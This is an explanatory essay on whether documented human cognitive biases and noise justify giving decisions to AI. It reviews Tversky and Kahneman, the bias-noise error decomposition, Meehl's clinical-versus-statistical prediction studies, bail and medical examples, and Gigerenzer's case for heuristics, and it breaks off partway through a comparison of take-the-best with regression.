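# Do documented human biases show that AI judgment would be better?

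## The argument from human bias to AI judgment, and the terms it uses

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of correctness, such as a rule of logic or probability. Psychologists have documented such biases in people for more than fifty years, and some writers consider them a reason to give decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Today AI mostly means large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, although researchers have tested simple statistical formulas against human experts for much longer.

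*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a well-known experiment on what they called anchoring, in which people start from an initial value, even an arbitrary one, and adjust too little. Participants estimated various percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10 and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

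The same article reports many such results. In one, participants read a description of a man named Dick that held no clue to his profession, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some had heard that the description came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants put the chance at about one half, as if the make-up of the group did not matter. Tversky and Kahneman found that even experienced researchers, who avoid the elementary mistakes, make similar ones on harder problems when they rely on intuition.

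Evidence of human bias easily leads to the thought that a machine would judge better. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, came close to treating this as settled in his Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. He described the acceptance of machine decisions as a question of "when" and not "if". Kahneman advised organisations to consider replacing people with a rule or an algorithm where the judgment is fairly simple, but he was more guarded about other judgments.

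Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People's judgments depart systematically from some standard.
2. Those departures are errors that cost something in real decisions.
3. An AI system would make fewer errors, or cheaper ones, on those same decisions.
4. The gain survives when people put the system to use, and other losses do not outweigh it.

Experiments on people alone can support the claim that people depart from a standard. If researchers also track the consequences of those judgments, the experiments can support the claim that the departures do harm. Such experiments can't support the remaining premises. The wheel experiment tested only people, so researchers would have to run it on a language model to learn whether the model would do better on the United Nations question. Even a model that did better might do little good in a hospital where doctors overrule it when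 it is right and follow it when it is wrong, or it might do harm that an error count leaves out.

### Bias, heuristic and noise

What counts as a cognitive bias depends heavily on the standard a researcher picks. In the wheel experiment, the standard is that an irrelevant number should not change an estimate, and researchers can apply it without knowing how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Some critics of this research accept the findings but reject the standards as too narrow. Critics can therefore challenge the data behind any reported bias or, separately, the standard used to identify it.

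A heuristic is a simple rule of judgment that ignores part of the available information. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This usually works because distant objects do look less sharp, but it makes things seem too far away in haze and too near in very clear air. A bias is the error that a heuristic produces under particular conditions. Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics were "quite useful" in general, which later popular accounts tend to leave out. *Cognitive bias in large language models* recounts that psychologists first studied biases to learn which heuristics people use, since each heuristic produces its own pattern of error. Researchers began to study biases for their own sake only later. The same paper counts a language model's output as a cognitive bias if it would count as one in a person.

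Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different judges or by one judge at different times. Sibony, in an interview with the McKinsey Quarterly, gave the example of two doctors who reach different diagnoses for one patient, at least one of whom must be wrong. Disagreement among film critics isn't noise, because nobody wants them all to agree. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Evan Nesterak that one can recognise bias in a single decision, such as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, whereas noise appears only in the statistics of many decisions. But an organisation can measure its noise without knowing any right answers, by giving the same case to several employees and seeing how much their judgments vary.

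### Other meanings of "bias"

Kahneman's example of the rejected woman involves a different sense of "bias". In public debate about AI, the word usually means unfairness to social groups. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes systemic, human and statistical bias. Systemic bias occurs when an institution's procedures favour some groups over others, with or without conscious prejudice. Human bias includes cognitive bias. Statistical bias is systematic error, as opposed to random error that balances out on average. A lending model could be free of anchoring, a cognitive bias, and still treat one group of applicants unfairly.

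Cognitive and statistical bias are easier to confuse, because Kahneman worked on both and *Noise* uses "bias" in the statistical sense. Suppose the true percentage in the wheel experiment had been 35, and the wheel had stopped equally often at 10 and 65. Estimates of 25 and 45 average 35, so the statistical bias would be zero and the whole effect of anchoring would be noise. If every participant had seen 65, the same anchoring would have produced a statistical bias of 10 points. Knowing that a cognitive bias is well documented is therefore not enough to predict whether a group's judgments will be off on average, or in which direction.

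From here on, "bias" without an adjective means cognitive bias, except in the error formula below, where it has its statistical meaning. "Unfairness" means unfair treatment of social groups.

### How bias and noise add up

Take a judge, human or machine, who estimates many quantities whose true values later come to light. The error of each estimate is the estimate minus the true value. Bias is the average of these errors, and noise is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter around that average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture the difference with teams at a shooting range. A team whose shots cluster tightly to one side of the bull's-eye is biased, and a team whose shots land all over the target is noisy. The usual overall measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, and it splits exactly:

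mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The proof starts from the fact that each error equals the average error plus a deviation from that average. Squaring this sum gives the square of the average error, the square of the deviation, and a cross term equal to twice the product of the average error and the deviation. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the cross term averages to zero over all the estimates.

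Suppose an expert and a model estimate the same repair bills. The expert has a bias of 10 dollars and noise of 20, for a mean squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. The model has a bias of 15 and noise of 5, for an error of 225 + 25 = 250. The model is more biased but also more accurate. Even with no bias, the expert would still have the larger error, because noise alone contributes 400. Kahneman suspected that noise causes more error than bias in many real settings. If he was right, even a long list of human biases leaves out much of what is wrong with human judgment.

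The same formula can also give human judgment the lower error. Averaging the estimates of four such experts halves the noise to 10 if their random errors are independent, and leaves the bias at 10. The total is then 100 + 100 = 200, which is better than the model's. Asking the model four times can at best remove its noise, which still leaves 225 from its bias. Squared error is also only one way to measure error. It treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, which is wrong wherever a missed tumour does more harm than a false alarm.

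### Coherence and accuracy

Coherence is the agreement of a person's judgments with one another and with the rules of logic and probability. Accuracy is their agreement with the facts, including later outcomes. The problem about Dick tests coherence, since the answers break a rule of probability whatever Dick does for a living. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) summarises the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's view that much of the disagreement about human competence comes from confusing the two standards. People often look irrational when tested for coherence but well adapted when tested for accuracy.

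Probabilities must be coherent to be fully accurate, but they can be coherent and still badly wrong. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) discusses a theorem that, under reasonable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens. If a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, for example, the total squared error is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in either weather. Giving each a 50% chance lowers the error to 0.50 in either weather. But if the forecaster fixes the inconsistency by changing to 60% rain and 40% no rain, the error is 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it stays dry. Becoming coherent therefore guarantees an improvement only if the forecaster chooses a coherent set that is more accurate in every outcome.

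Studies disagree about whether people with more coherent beliefs are also more accurate. Zhu and colleagues asked 268 people, from poker novices to regular players, how often certain three-card combinations come up, and did the same with coloured balls in an urn. They measured coherence and accuracy on separate sets of questions so that the two scores would not be linked automatically. More coherent people were also more accurate, at every level of experience. But Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer and found that those with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average. Zhu and colleagues think that the link is always there but often too weak for a study to detect, which would explain a missing correlation better than a reversed one. Card odds are also fixed and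 can be calculated, which isn't true of the odds in most decisions that people propose to give to AI.

For the argument about AI, this means that evidence that people depart from a standard does not establish that the departures harm them. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that violations of coherence harm people, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones. Determining whether anchoring in particular does harm outside the laboratory requires separate evidence.

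### How a language model is made

A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it by running it on an enormous amount of existing text and repeatedly adjusting the settings to make the words that actually come next more probable. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists training data that includes publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by a program). People wrote much of this text, with whatever habits of judgment they have, and this training favors true sentences only to the extent that they are likely in the text.

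Developers then train the model on human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the settings to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which are usually but not always accurate. Developers of recent models also use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and attempts that end in a correct answer earn the reward. Findings about a model that answers immediately may not hold for one that first reasons step by step.

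The finished model still produces only probabilities for the next word, and the software that runs it usually picks a word partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, whereas a fixed formula always returns the same output for the same data. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for treating machine learning as noiseless, like a fixed rule.

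The noise in language models' judgments varies a great deal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly, and about one verdict in seven changed. No verdict changed on roughly a third of the 29 tasks, but more than a fifth changed on eight others. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one benchmark gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, although newer and larger models were more consistent than older ones on another benchmark. Scores were steadier in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), where a model predicted fans' ratings of an event from what they had written about it. It gave the same score on all three runs in 80.9% of 11,020 cases, and nearly all the remaining scores differed by a single point. Its agreement with the true ratings was 67%.

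## The case for handing judgment to formulas and machines

The argument from bias needs evidence that a machine would make fewer errors than people on the same decisions. Researchers began collecting it in the 1920s by comparing two ways to make predictions from the facts of a case. In clinical judgment, an expert such as a psychiatrist combines the facts informally. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule or formula combines them, so the same data always produce the same output. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and was still defending mechanical prediction more than forty years later.

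Grove and Meehl argued in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that using the less accurate prediction method to decide on someone's parole, treatment or education is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They compared using clinical judgment to looking over a heap of supermarket shopping and guessing the total instead of letting the clerk add it up.

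Kahneman gave blunter advice at a 2017 conference: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." The text appeared as Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. He was famous for his work on biases, but he told the audience that most errors are better viewed as random noise, and that he might be partly responsible for people's habit of explaining them by bias. Because people who see the same thing twice respond differently each time, he thought even a mediocre algorithm could beat them by removing the noise. By the error formula above, this works only if the algorithm's own bias adds less error than the noise it removes.

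Kahneman also claimed that a program that observed someone's choices would choose better for that person, again because it would be free of noise. Evidence about predictions doesn't establish this, because a diner who orders fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday may want something different.

Sunstein, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Noise* with Kahneman, puts more weight on bias. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he expects algorithms to improve accuracy in many settings because they reduce both bias and noise. He adds that they can reveal human biases nobody had named before.

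### What the comparisons found

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Recht reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

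Accounts differ on how well the prison psychiatrists did at the same task. Recht describes two psychiatrists and 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and when they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's count was right 86% of the time about successes and 51% about violations. It beat the better psychiatrist by one point on successes and tied the better one on violations, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, whom they rate slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They trace the figure of 1,000 men to an error in Meehl's own book. The count also covered every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

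In two studies from the 1940s, the experts had more help. In one, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from test results, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades did about as well for women and better for men. In the other, psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The staff correctly identified 49% of the patients who did not improve, while a 30-item scale correctly identified 85%. Many of the scale's items were the staff's own impressions of the patient. Mechanical prediction can therefore use human impressions as data, since "mechanical" describes only how the data are combined.

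Meehl found about 20 studies for his book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. Grove and Meehl say that the formula did at least as well in every one, after a correction to one study that Meehl had counted in the clinicians' favor.

The largest later review is Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another meta-analysis, limited to statistical methods, in 2006. Summaries of these reviews give slightly different scores:

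| Source | What it counts | Formula better | About equal | Clinicians better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl | 136 studies | 64 (47%) | 64 (47%) | 8 (6%) |
| Grove and colleagues | the same review, across several analyses | 33–47% | the rest | 6–16% |
| Recht, on Grove and colleagues | 136 predictions | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Recht, on Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |

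The result depends heavily on what counts as a win. Grove and Meehl required a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. Recht describes it as about five percentage points. Ties matter even more, because they make up nearly half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But according to the same article, a commercial computer report on a personality test costs about $30, more than it would cost to have most clinicians read the test themselves. So a tie doesn't always favour the machine, and claiming that formulas are never worse than clinicians is safer than claiming that they are always better.

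Of the 72 studies with a clear winner, formulas won 64 and clinicians won 8, whereas equally good methods should have split them about evenly. This result is impressive because most of the studies gave clinicians extra information and none gave the formula more than the clinicians had. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could skip the hard cases. Clinicians' experience and training made little difference. The eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a speciality in which experts reliably do better.

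Formulas have only a modest advantage over clinicians. The blog Conversable Economist quotes Sunstein's figures for the median study, in which formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. Five more correct predictions in every hundred would matter a great deal to a health service with millions of patients, but any one patient would learn little more about what will happen to them.

### Why an equation can beat the expert it copies

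Kahneman's main evidence for noise was a finding that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that used the test scores to predict that clinician's judgments. Although the equations were fitted without using the patients' actual diagnoses, each one predicted those diagnoses better than the clinician it copied.

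An equation of this kind captures the weight that a clinician usually gives to each score and applies those weights identically to every patient, which the clinician can't do. This removes the effects of tiredness, the memory of a recent patient, and anything else that made the clinician deviate from those weights. It also removes any insight that the equation can't express, so the equation is more accurate than the clinician only if the deviations are mostly noise.

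Psychologists express this trade-off in the lens model equation, which Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, used to compare experts with their copies:

r = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Here r is the expert's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcomes, and Rs measures how well the copy, a weighted sum fitted to the expert's judgments, predicts those judgments. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. C is the correlation between their errors, and it is above zero when the expert's deviations from the copy contain real knowledge. The copy's accuracy is G × Re.

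Suppose that G is 0.8, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.8. The copy then has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the expert's deviations are noise, C is zero and the expert's accuracy is 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.38. If C is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.14, raising the expert's accuracy to 0.53, above the copy's. The two are equally accurate when C is 0.2. An expert who seems inconsistent can therefore still be worth keeping if enough of the inconsistency reflects real information that the copy misses.

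Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 35 studies with 52 judgment tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. On average, the formula that copied a judge had a correlation with the outcome 0.07 higher than the judge's own. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. The estimated average gain rose to 0.23 when they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems. They write that the copies won on 42 of the 52 tasks, but their task-by-task results show 35 wins, six ties and 11 losses. Goldberg's effect is common, but for experienced professionals it is often too small to justify replacing them.

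An equation copied from an expert's judgments also owes less to the expert's wisdom than it first seems to. Grove and Meehl cite work by the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, who found that equations with randomly chosen weights did as well as equations copied from clinicians. In a 1979 article, Dawes defended such "improper" equations, including ones that weight every factor equally. They work because the factors usually overlap. If two test scores on the same scale correlate at 0.5, a total that counts one score double correlates at 0.98 with a total that counts both equally, so the choice of weights barely changes who ranks highest. The equation's success depends on choosing relevant factors and knowing whether each one is a good or a bad sign, and people with experience of the cases usually make those choices.

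An equation modeled on an expert's judgments also keeps the expert's systematic mistakes. If a clinician habitually gives too much weight to one test score, the equation will too. Goldberg's result supports Kahneman's claim about noise but doesn't show how to correct bias.

### Bail and heart attacks

To remove bias as well, a formula has to learn from outcomes. Sunstein's main example is a study of bail in the United States, where judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial by predicting what they would do if released. In the study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on information that judges have at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record. Sunstein reports in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, a lecture published by the Blog of the APA, that the algorithm could cut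 crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime.

Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5% of the people whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 62.7% of those released were arrested again. Sunstein attributes this to Current Offense Bias, in which judges treat dangerous defendants as safe when the current charge is minor, and safe ones as dangerous when it is serious. He also describes a Mugshot Bias, based on a later study in which judges more often released defendants who looked well groomed in their police photographs.

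These gains come from simulations, which face a problem statisticians call selective labels. Researchers can see whether released defendants commit crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jail people because of something alarming in the courtroom that no file records, an algorithm may wrongly rate those people as no riskier than released defendants with similar files.

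Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the problem by relying on courts' almost random assignment of cases, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten riskiest to jail. Researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved, because all of them were released, so they can compare that group's crime rate with that of the strict judge's 80 without guessing how jailed people would have behaved. But this tests only whether the algorithm is better than a judge at choosing whom else to jail. If it also released people whom even lenient judges jail, researchers would have to assume how those people would behave. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical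 methods for the same problem, which their developers demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

The bail data support Kahneman's account too. In the working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal. But not all judges have the same weaknesses. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Sunstein himself cites work in which the best 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked.

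Sunstein's medical example is a 2022 study by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Sunstein reads it as evidence that doctors give too much weight to current symptoms and demographic traits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk and did not test others with high predicted risk. The gain would come from moving tests from the low-risk patients to the high-risk ones. Here, too, the outcome is partly hidden, because only tested patients have test results. But the researchers could check untested patients' records for later heart attacks and deaths. They also compared shifts in which similar patients came in but doctors tested more or fewer of them.

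Simulations that show gains from an algorithm assume that people will follow it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied real sentencing after judges began to receive risk scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges used their discretion to be lenient with young defendants.

Better data analysis can't make everything predictable either. Sunstein describes a contest in which 160 teams used detailed records of children's first nine years to predict how they and their families would be doing when the children were 15. None of the teams predicted well, and for single events, such as a parent losing a job, they were only slightly better than chance. Sunstein thinks romances and revolutions are hard to predict for similar reasons, since they depend on chance meetings and on preferences that people hide.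 This unpredictability weakens the argument for paying for a machine, but it gives no reason to prefer human judgment, since a person would usually do no better.

### Why the statistical rule almost has to win

Recht, a machine-learning researcher, thinks Meehl's result follows almost by definition from the kind of problem Meehl chose. Meehl considered only questions with a small set of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. He required machine-readable data and judged each method by its average success over many cases. Recht shows that under these conditions the best possible method is a statistical rule.

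Let x be the recorded facts about a person, and let y be 1 if the event being predicted happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction p is a number from 0 to 1, and everyone with the same x must receive the same p. A penalty S(p, y), agreed beforehand, is larger for worse predictions. The aim is to minimize the average penalty over all N people.

Now sort people into groups with identical facts. Let n be the number of people in a group, and q the share of them for whom the event happens. That share incurs the penalty S(p, 1) and the others incur S(p, 0), so

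average penalty = the sum over all groups of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

Each bracket concerns a single group, so one can find the best p for each group separately. The only thing about the people in the group that enters the bracket is q, the rate at which the event happens among them. Whatever penalty one chooses, then, the best prediction depends only on that rate. With the squared penalty (p − y)², known as the Brier score, the bracket becomes

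q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected error is smallest when the predicted probability, p, equals the true rate of the outcome, q. Nobody knows q in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rate among earlier cases is a good estimate. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for cases where the choice of measure determines which method is best.

Suppose that 100 parolees have identical files and 30 of them will violate parole. A rule that gives each man a risk of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A psychiatrist, acting on hunches, gives 50 of the men a risk of 0.5 and the other 50 a risk of 0.1. If the hunches are worthless, each prediction is 0.2 away from the true rate, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 and makes the average penalty 0.25. But if the psychiatrist has seen something that isn't in the files, and 25 men in the first group and five in the second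 violate parole, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.09. Their average is 0.17, which is lower than the rule's.

The derivation shows only that nobody can beat the true rates using just the facts in x. It doesn't show that an actual formula has found those rates, or that an expert with more information must lose. Ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 groups, many of which will contain few or no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Populations also change, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, clinicians had more information than the formula but still rarely beat it. Logic alone can't explain that result, which is an empirical finding about how poorly people use what they know.

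### The broken leg

Meehl anticipated the objection that an expert may notice something the formula misses. In his example, a formula gives a professor a high probability of going to the cinema on Friday night (84% in Grove and Meehl's version, 90% in Recht's), but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would ignore the formula, which has no entry for broken legs because they are so rare. Rare facts are common when taken together, so experts might have many good reasons to overrule a formula.

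Grove and Meehl answer by dividing the cases into those where the expert and the formula agree and those where they differ. The two are equally accurate where they agree, so an expert who was right more often than the formula where they differ would also be ahead overall. In 100 yes-or-no cases with 20 disagreements, an expert who was right in 12 of the 20 would finish four cases ahead. The studies show that experts rarely finish ahead, so their departures from the formula can't usually be right more often than wrong.

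A hip cast is also easy to see, and everyone knows that it keeps a person at home. Most clinical hunches rest on facts that are harder to confirm and whose effects are less well known. When a parole board makes an exception because a prisoner seems to have changed, it is uncertain both whether the prisoner has changed and how that would affect their behaviour.

Yet Grove and Meehl concede that their arithmetic combines disagreements in which the expert spotted a real exception and those in which the expert weighed the ordinary facts badly. Bad weighing could be common enough to hide the benefit of the good exceptions. If so, telling experts never to make exceptions could make their judgments worse, since they would lose the good exceptions and still misweigh everything else. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts should learn to trust the formula in general and overrule it only for something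 as clear as a broken leg. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

### Where doctors hold their own

Diagnosis in ordinary medical care offers weaker support for Meehl. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies that tested doctors and statistical rules on the same patients, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions, such as blood clots and broken ankles. They judged each method by how many patients it cleared of disease and how many of those patients had the disease, rather than by a single accuracy score.

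The rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons. In nine of those 36, the rule also cleared more patients, which would spare people unnecessary tests. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in two, and in those two it raised more false alarms.

Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences reflect how cautious each method is. In a study of more than 8,000 emergency patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, one rule cleared 24% of them, and 1.3% of those it cleared had a clot. Doctors cleared 67%, of whom 3.0% had a clot. Neither is simply more accurate, and the data can't show which is preferable, because that depends on how the harm of a missed clot compares with that of scanning many healthy people.

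The review is more consistent with the older ones than it seems. Ties were common in those too, and a count of overall accuracy can hide the trade-off that Sanders and colleagues set out to measure. The doctors in their review had also examined the patients, and most had recorded the relevant signs on a structured form, which may have made their judgment more systematic. The studies had flaws, but the reviewers thought that one common weakness probably favoured the rules. The formula's advantage therefore seems smaller, and sometimes absent, where a trained person can examine the case directly and the disease is already present.

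### From a formula to a language model

Nearly all of this evidence concerns rules that someone could write down. It doesn't extend to language models just because they also run on computers. Grove and Meehl warned against a similar mistake, noting that a computer-printed interpretation of a patient's test is not automatically a statistical prediction. A statistical prediction uses the recorded outcomes of similar cases, and a program can produce an opinion without them.

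Recht's derivation applies to a language model only if the model's answers match the rates at which things happen. A parole formula gets its rates from parolees. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about parole may have learned something close to those rates, or only what people tend to write about criminals. A developer could train it further on the outcomes of real cases, which would make Meehl's evidence much more relevant to it. But the model would then also have the problem of selective labels, because its training cases would come from decisions that people had already made.

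Kahneman's argument from noise applies only partly to language models, because they are noisy too. But averaging several runs of a model reduces its noise, and usually costs far less than averaging the judgments of several experts.

In other ways, a language model can do more than Meehl's formulas could. Recht notes that such models can now process detailed health records, which makes far more information machine-readable. A model could read a nurse's notes and rate how withdrawn a patient seems, and a fixed formula could combine that rating with other facts, just as the electroshock scale combined the impressions of hospital staff. A model might also find the broken leg in the notes and adjust its prediction. But it would then be making exceptions as a clinician does, so someone would have to apply Meehl's test to it too and count how often its exceptions turned out to be right.

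## The case that human shortcuts suit the world they are used in

Some of the formulas that beat experts were very crude. Burgess only counted favourable factors, and Dawes defended equations that weight every factor equally. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, concludes from such results that if a formula can predict well while ignoring information, a person who ignores information may be reasoning well too.

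Gigerenzer judges a heuristic by how accurate it is in a particular environment rather than by whether it obeys the rules of logic or probability. He calls the fit between a heuristic and its environment ecological rationality. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) credits the idea to Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade.

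On this view, no heuristic is good or bad in itself. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), give the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. The player can ignore the wind, spin and speed, watch the ball, and run so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This rule works once the ball is high in the air, but just after the ball leaves the bat the player needs a slightly different one.

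Psychologists had long accepted that shortcuts save effort but lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton go further, arguing that a shortcut can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, so even someone with unlimited time and effortless access to information could do better by using it. They call this a less-is-more effect. They mean that beyond some point more information or calculation makes judgments less accurate, not that knowing less is always better.

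### Why a wrong assumption can beat the data

The explanation comes from statistics, and concerns rules that people or machines learn from a sample of cases:

total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

If someone fits the same kind of rule to many fresh samples of the same size, bias is the gap between the average of the fitted rules and the truth. Variance is how widely the fitted rules scatter around that average. Irreducible error is the error that would remain even if one knew the true pattern exactly.

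Suppose a baker opens a second shop, which will sell 52 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The baker doesn't know this and could assume 50, the average at the first shop. That estimate has a bias of 2 and no variance, because it doesn't depend on sales at the new shop, so its squared error is 4. Or the baker could average the sales of the first n days. That estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 36/n, which is 9 after four days, 4 after nine and 1 after 36. For the first eight days, the wrong assumption gives the lower expected squared error.

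Flexible methods have more variance because they can fit more of the chance variation in a sample, a problem called overfitting. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more bends they allowed a curve, the more closely it fitted the sampled days, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted other days. In an artificial example where the true pattern had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, although only the degree 10 curve could match the true pattern.

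Variance in this sense is different from noise between judges. If two hospitals each fit an equation to 50 of their own patients, they will get somewhat different weights, which is variance. Neither equation is noisy, because each gives the same patient the same score every time. A tired nurse who misapplies a fixed rule is noisy, even though the rule has no variance. When experts learn from different patients, the variance in what they have learned leads them to disagree, and that disagreement is noise. Replacing those experts with one fitted formula, as Kahneman advised, removes the disagreement, but if the formula comes from a small sample, its weights may still be far from the right ones.

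### One good reason against a weighted sum

Gigerenzer's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Each cue has a validity:

validity = correct answers the cue gives ÷ all answers the cue gives

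A cue distinguishes two cities only when it is true of one and false of the other. Someone using take-the-best checks the cues from the most valid to the least and stops at the first that distinguishes the cities. If the football cue comes first and only one city has a team, the person picks that city even if every other cue points to the other.

Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, instead weights every cue to fit the known cases as closely as possible, then adds them all up. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two methods in 1999 on 20 real data sets, covering questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They also tested tallying, which weights all cues equally. They fitted each method to part of the data and then used it to predict the rest.

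| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

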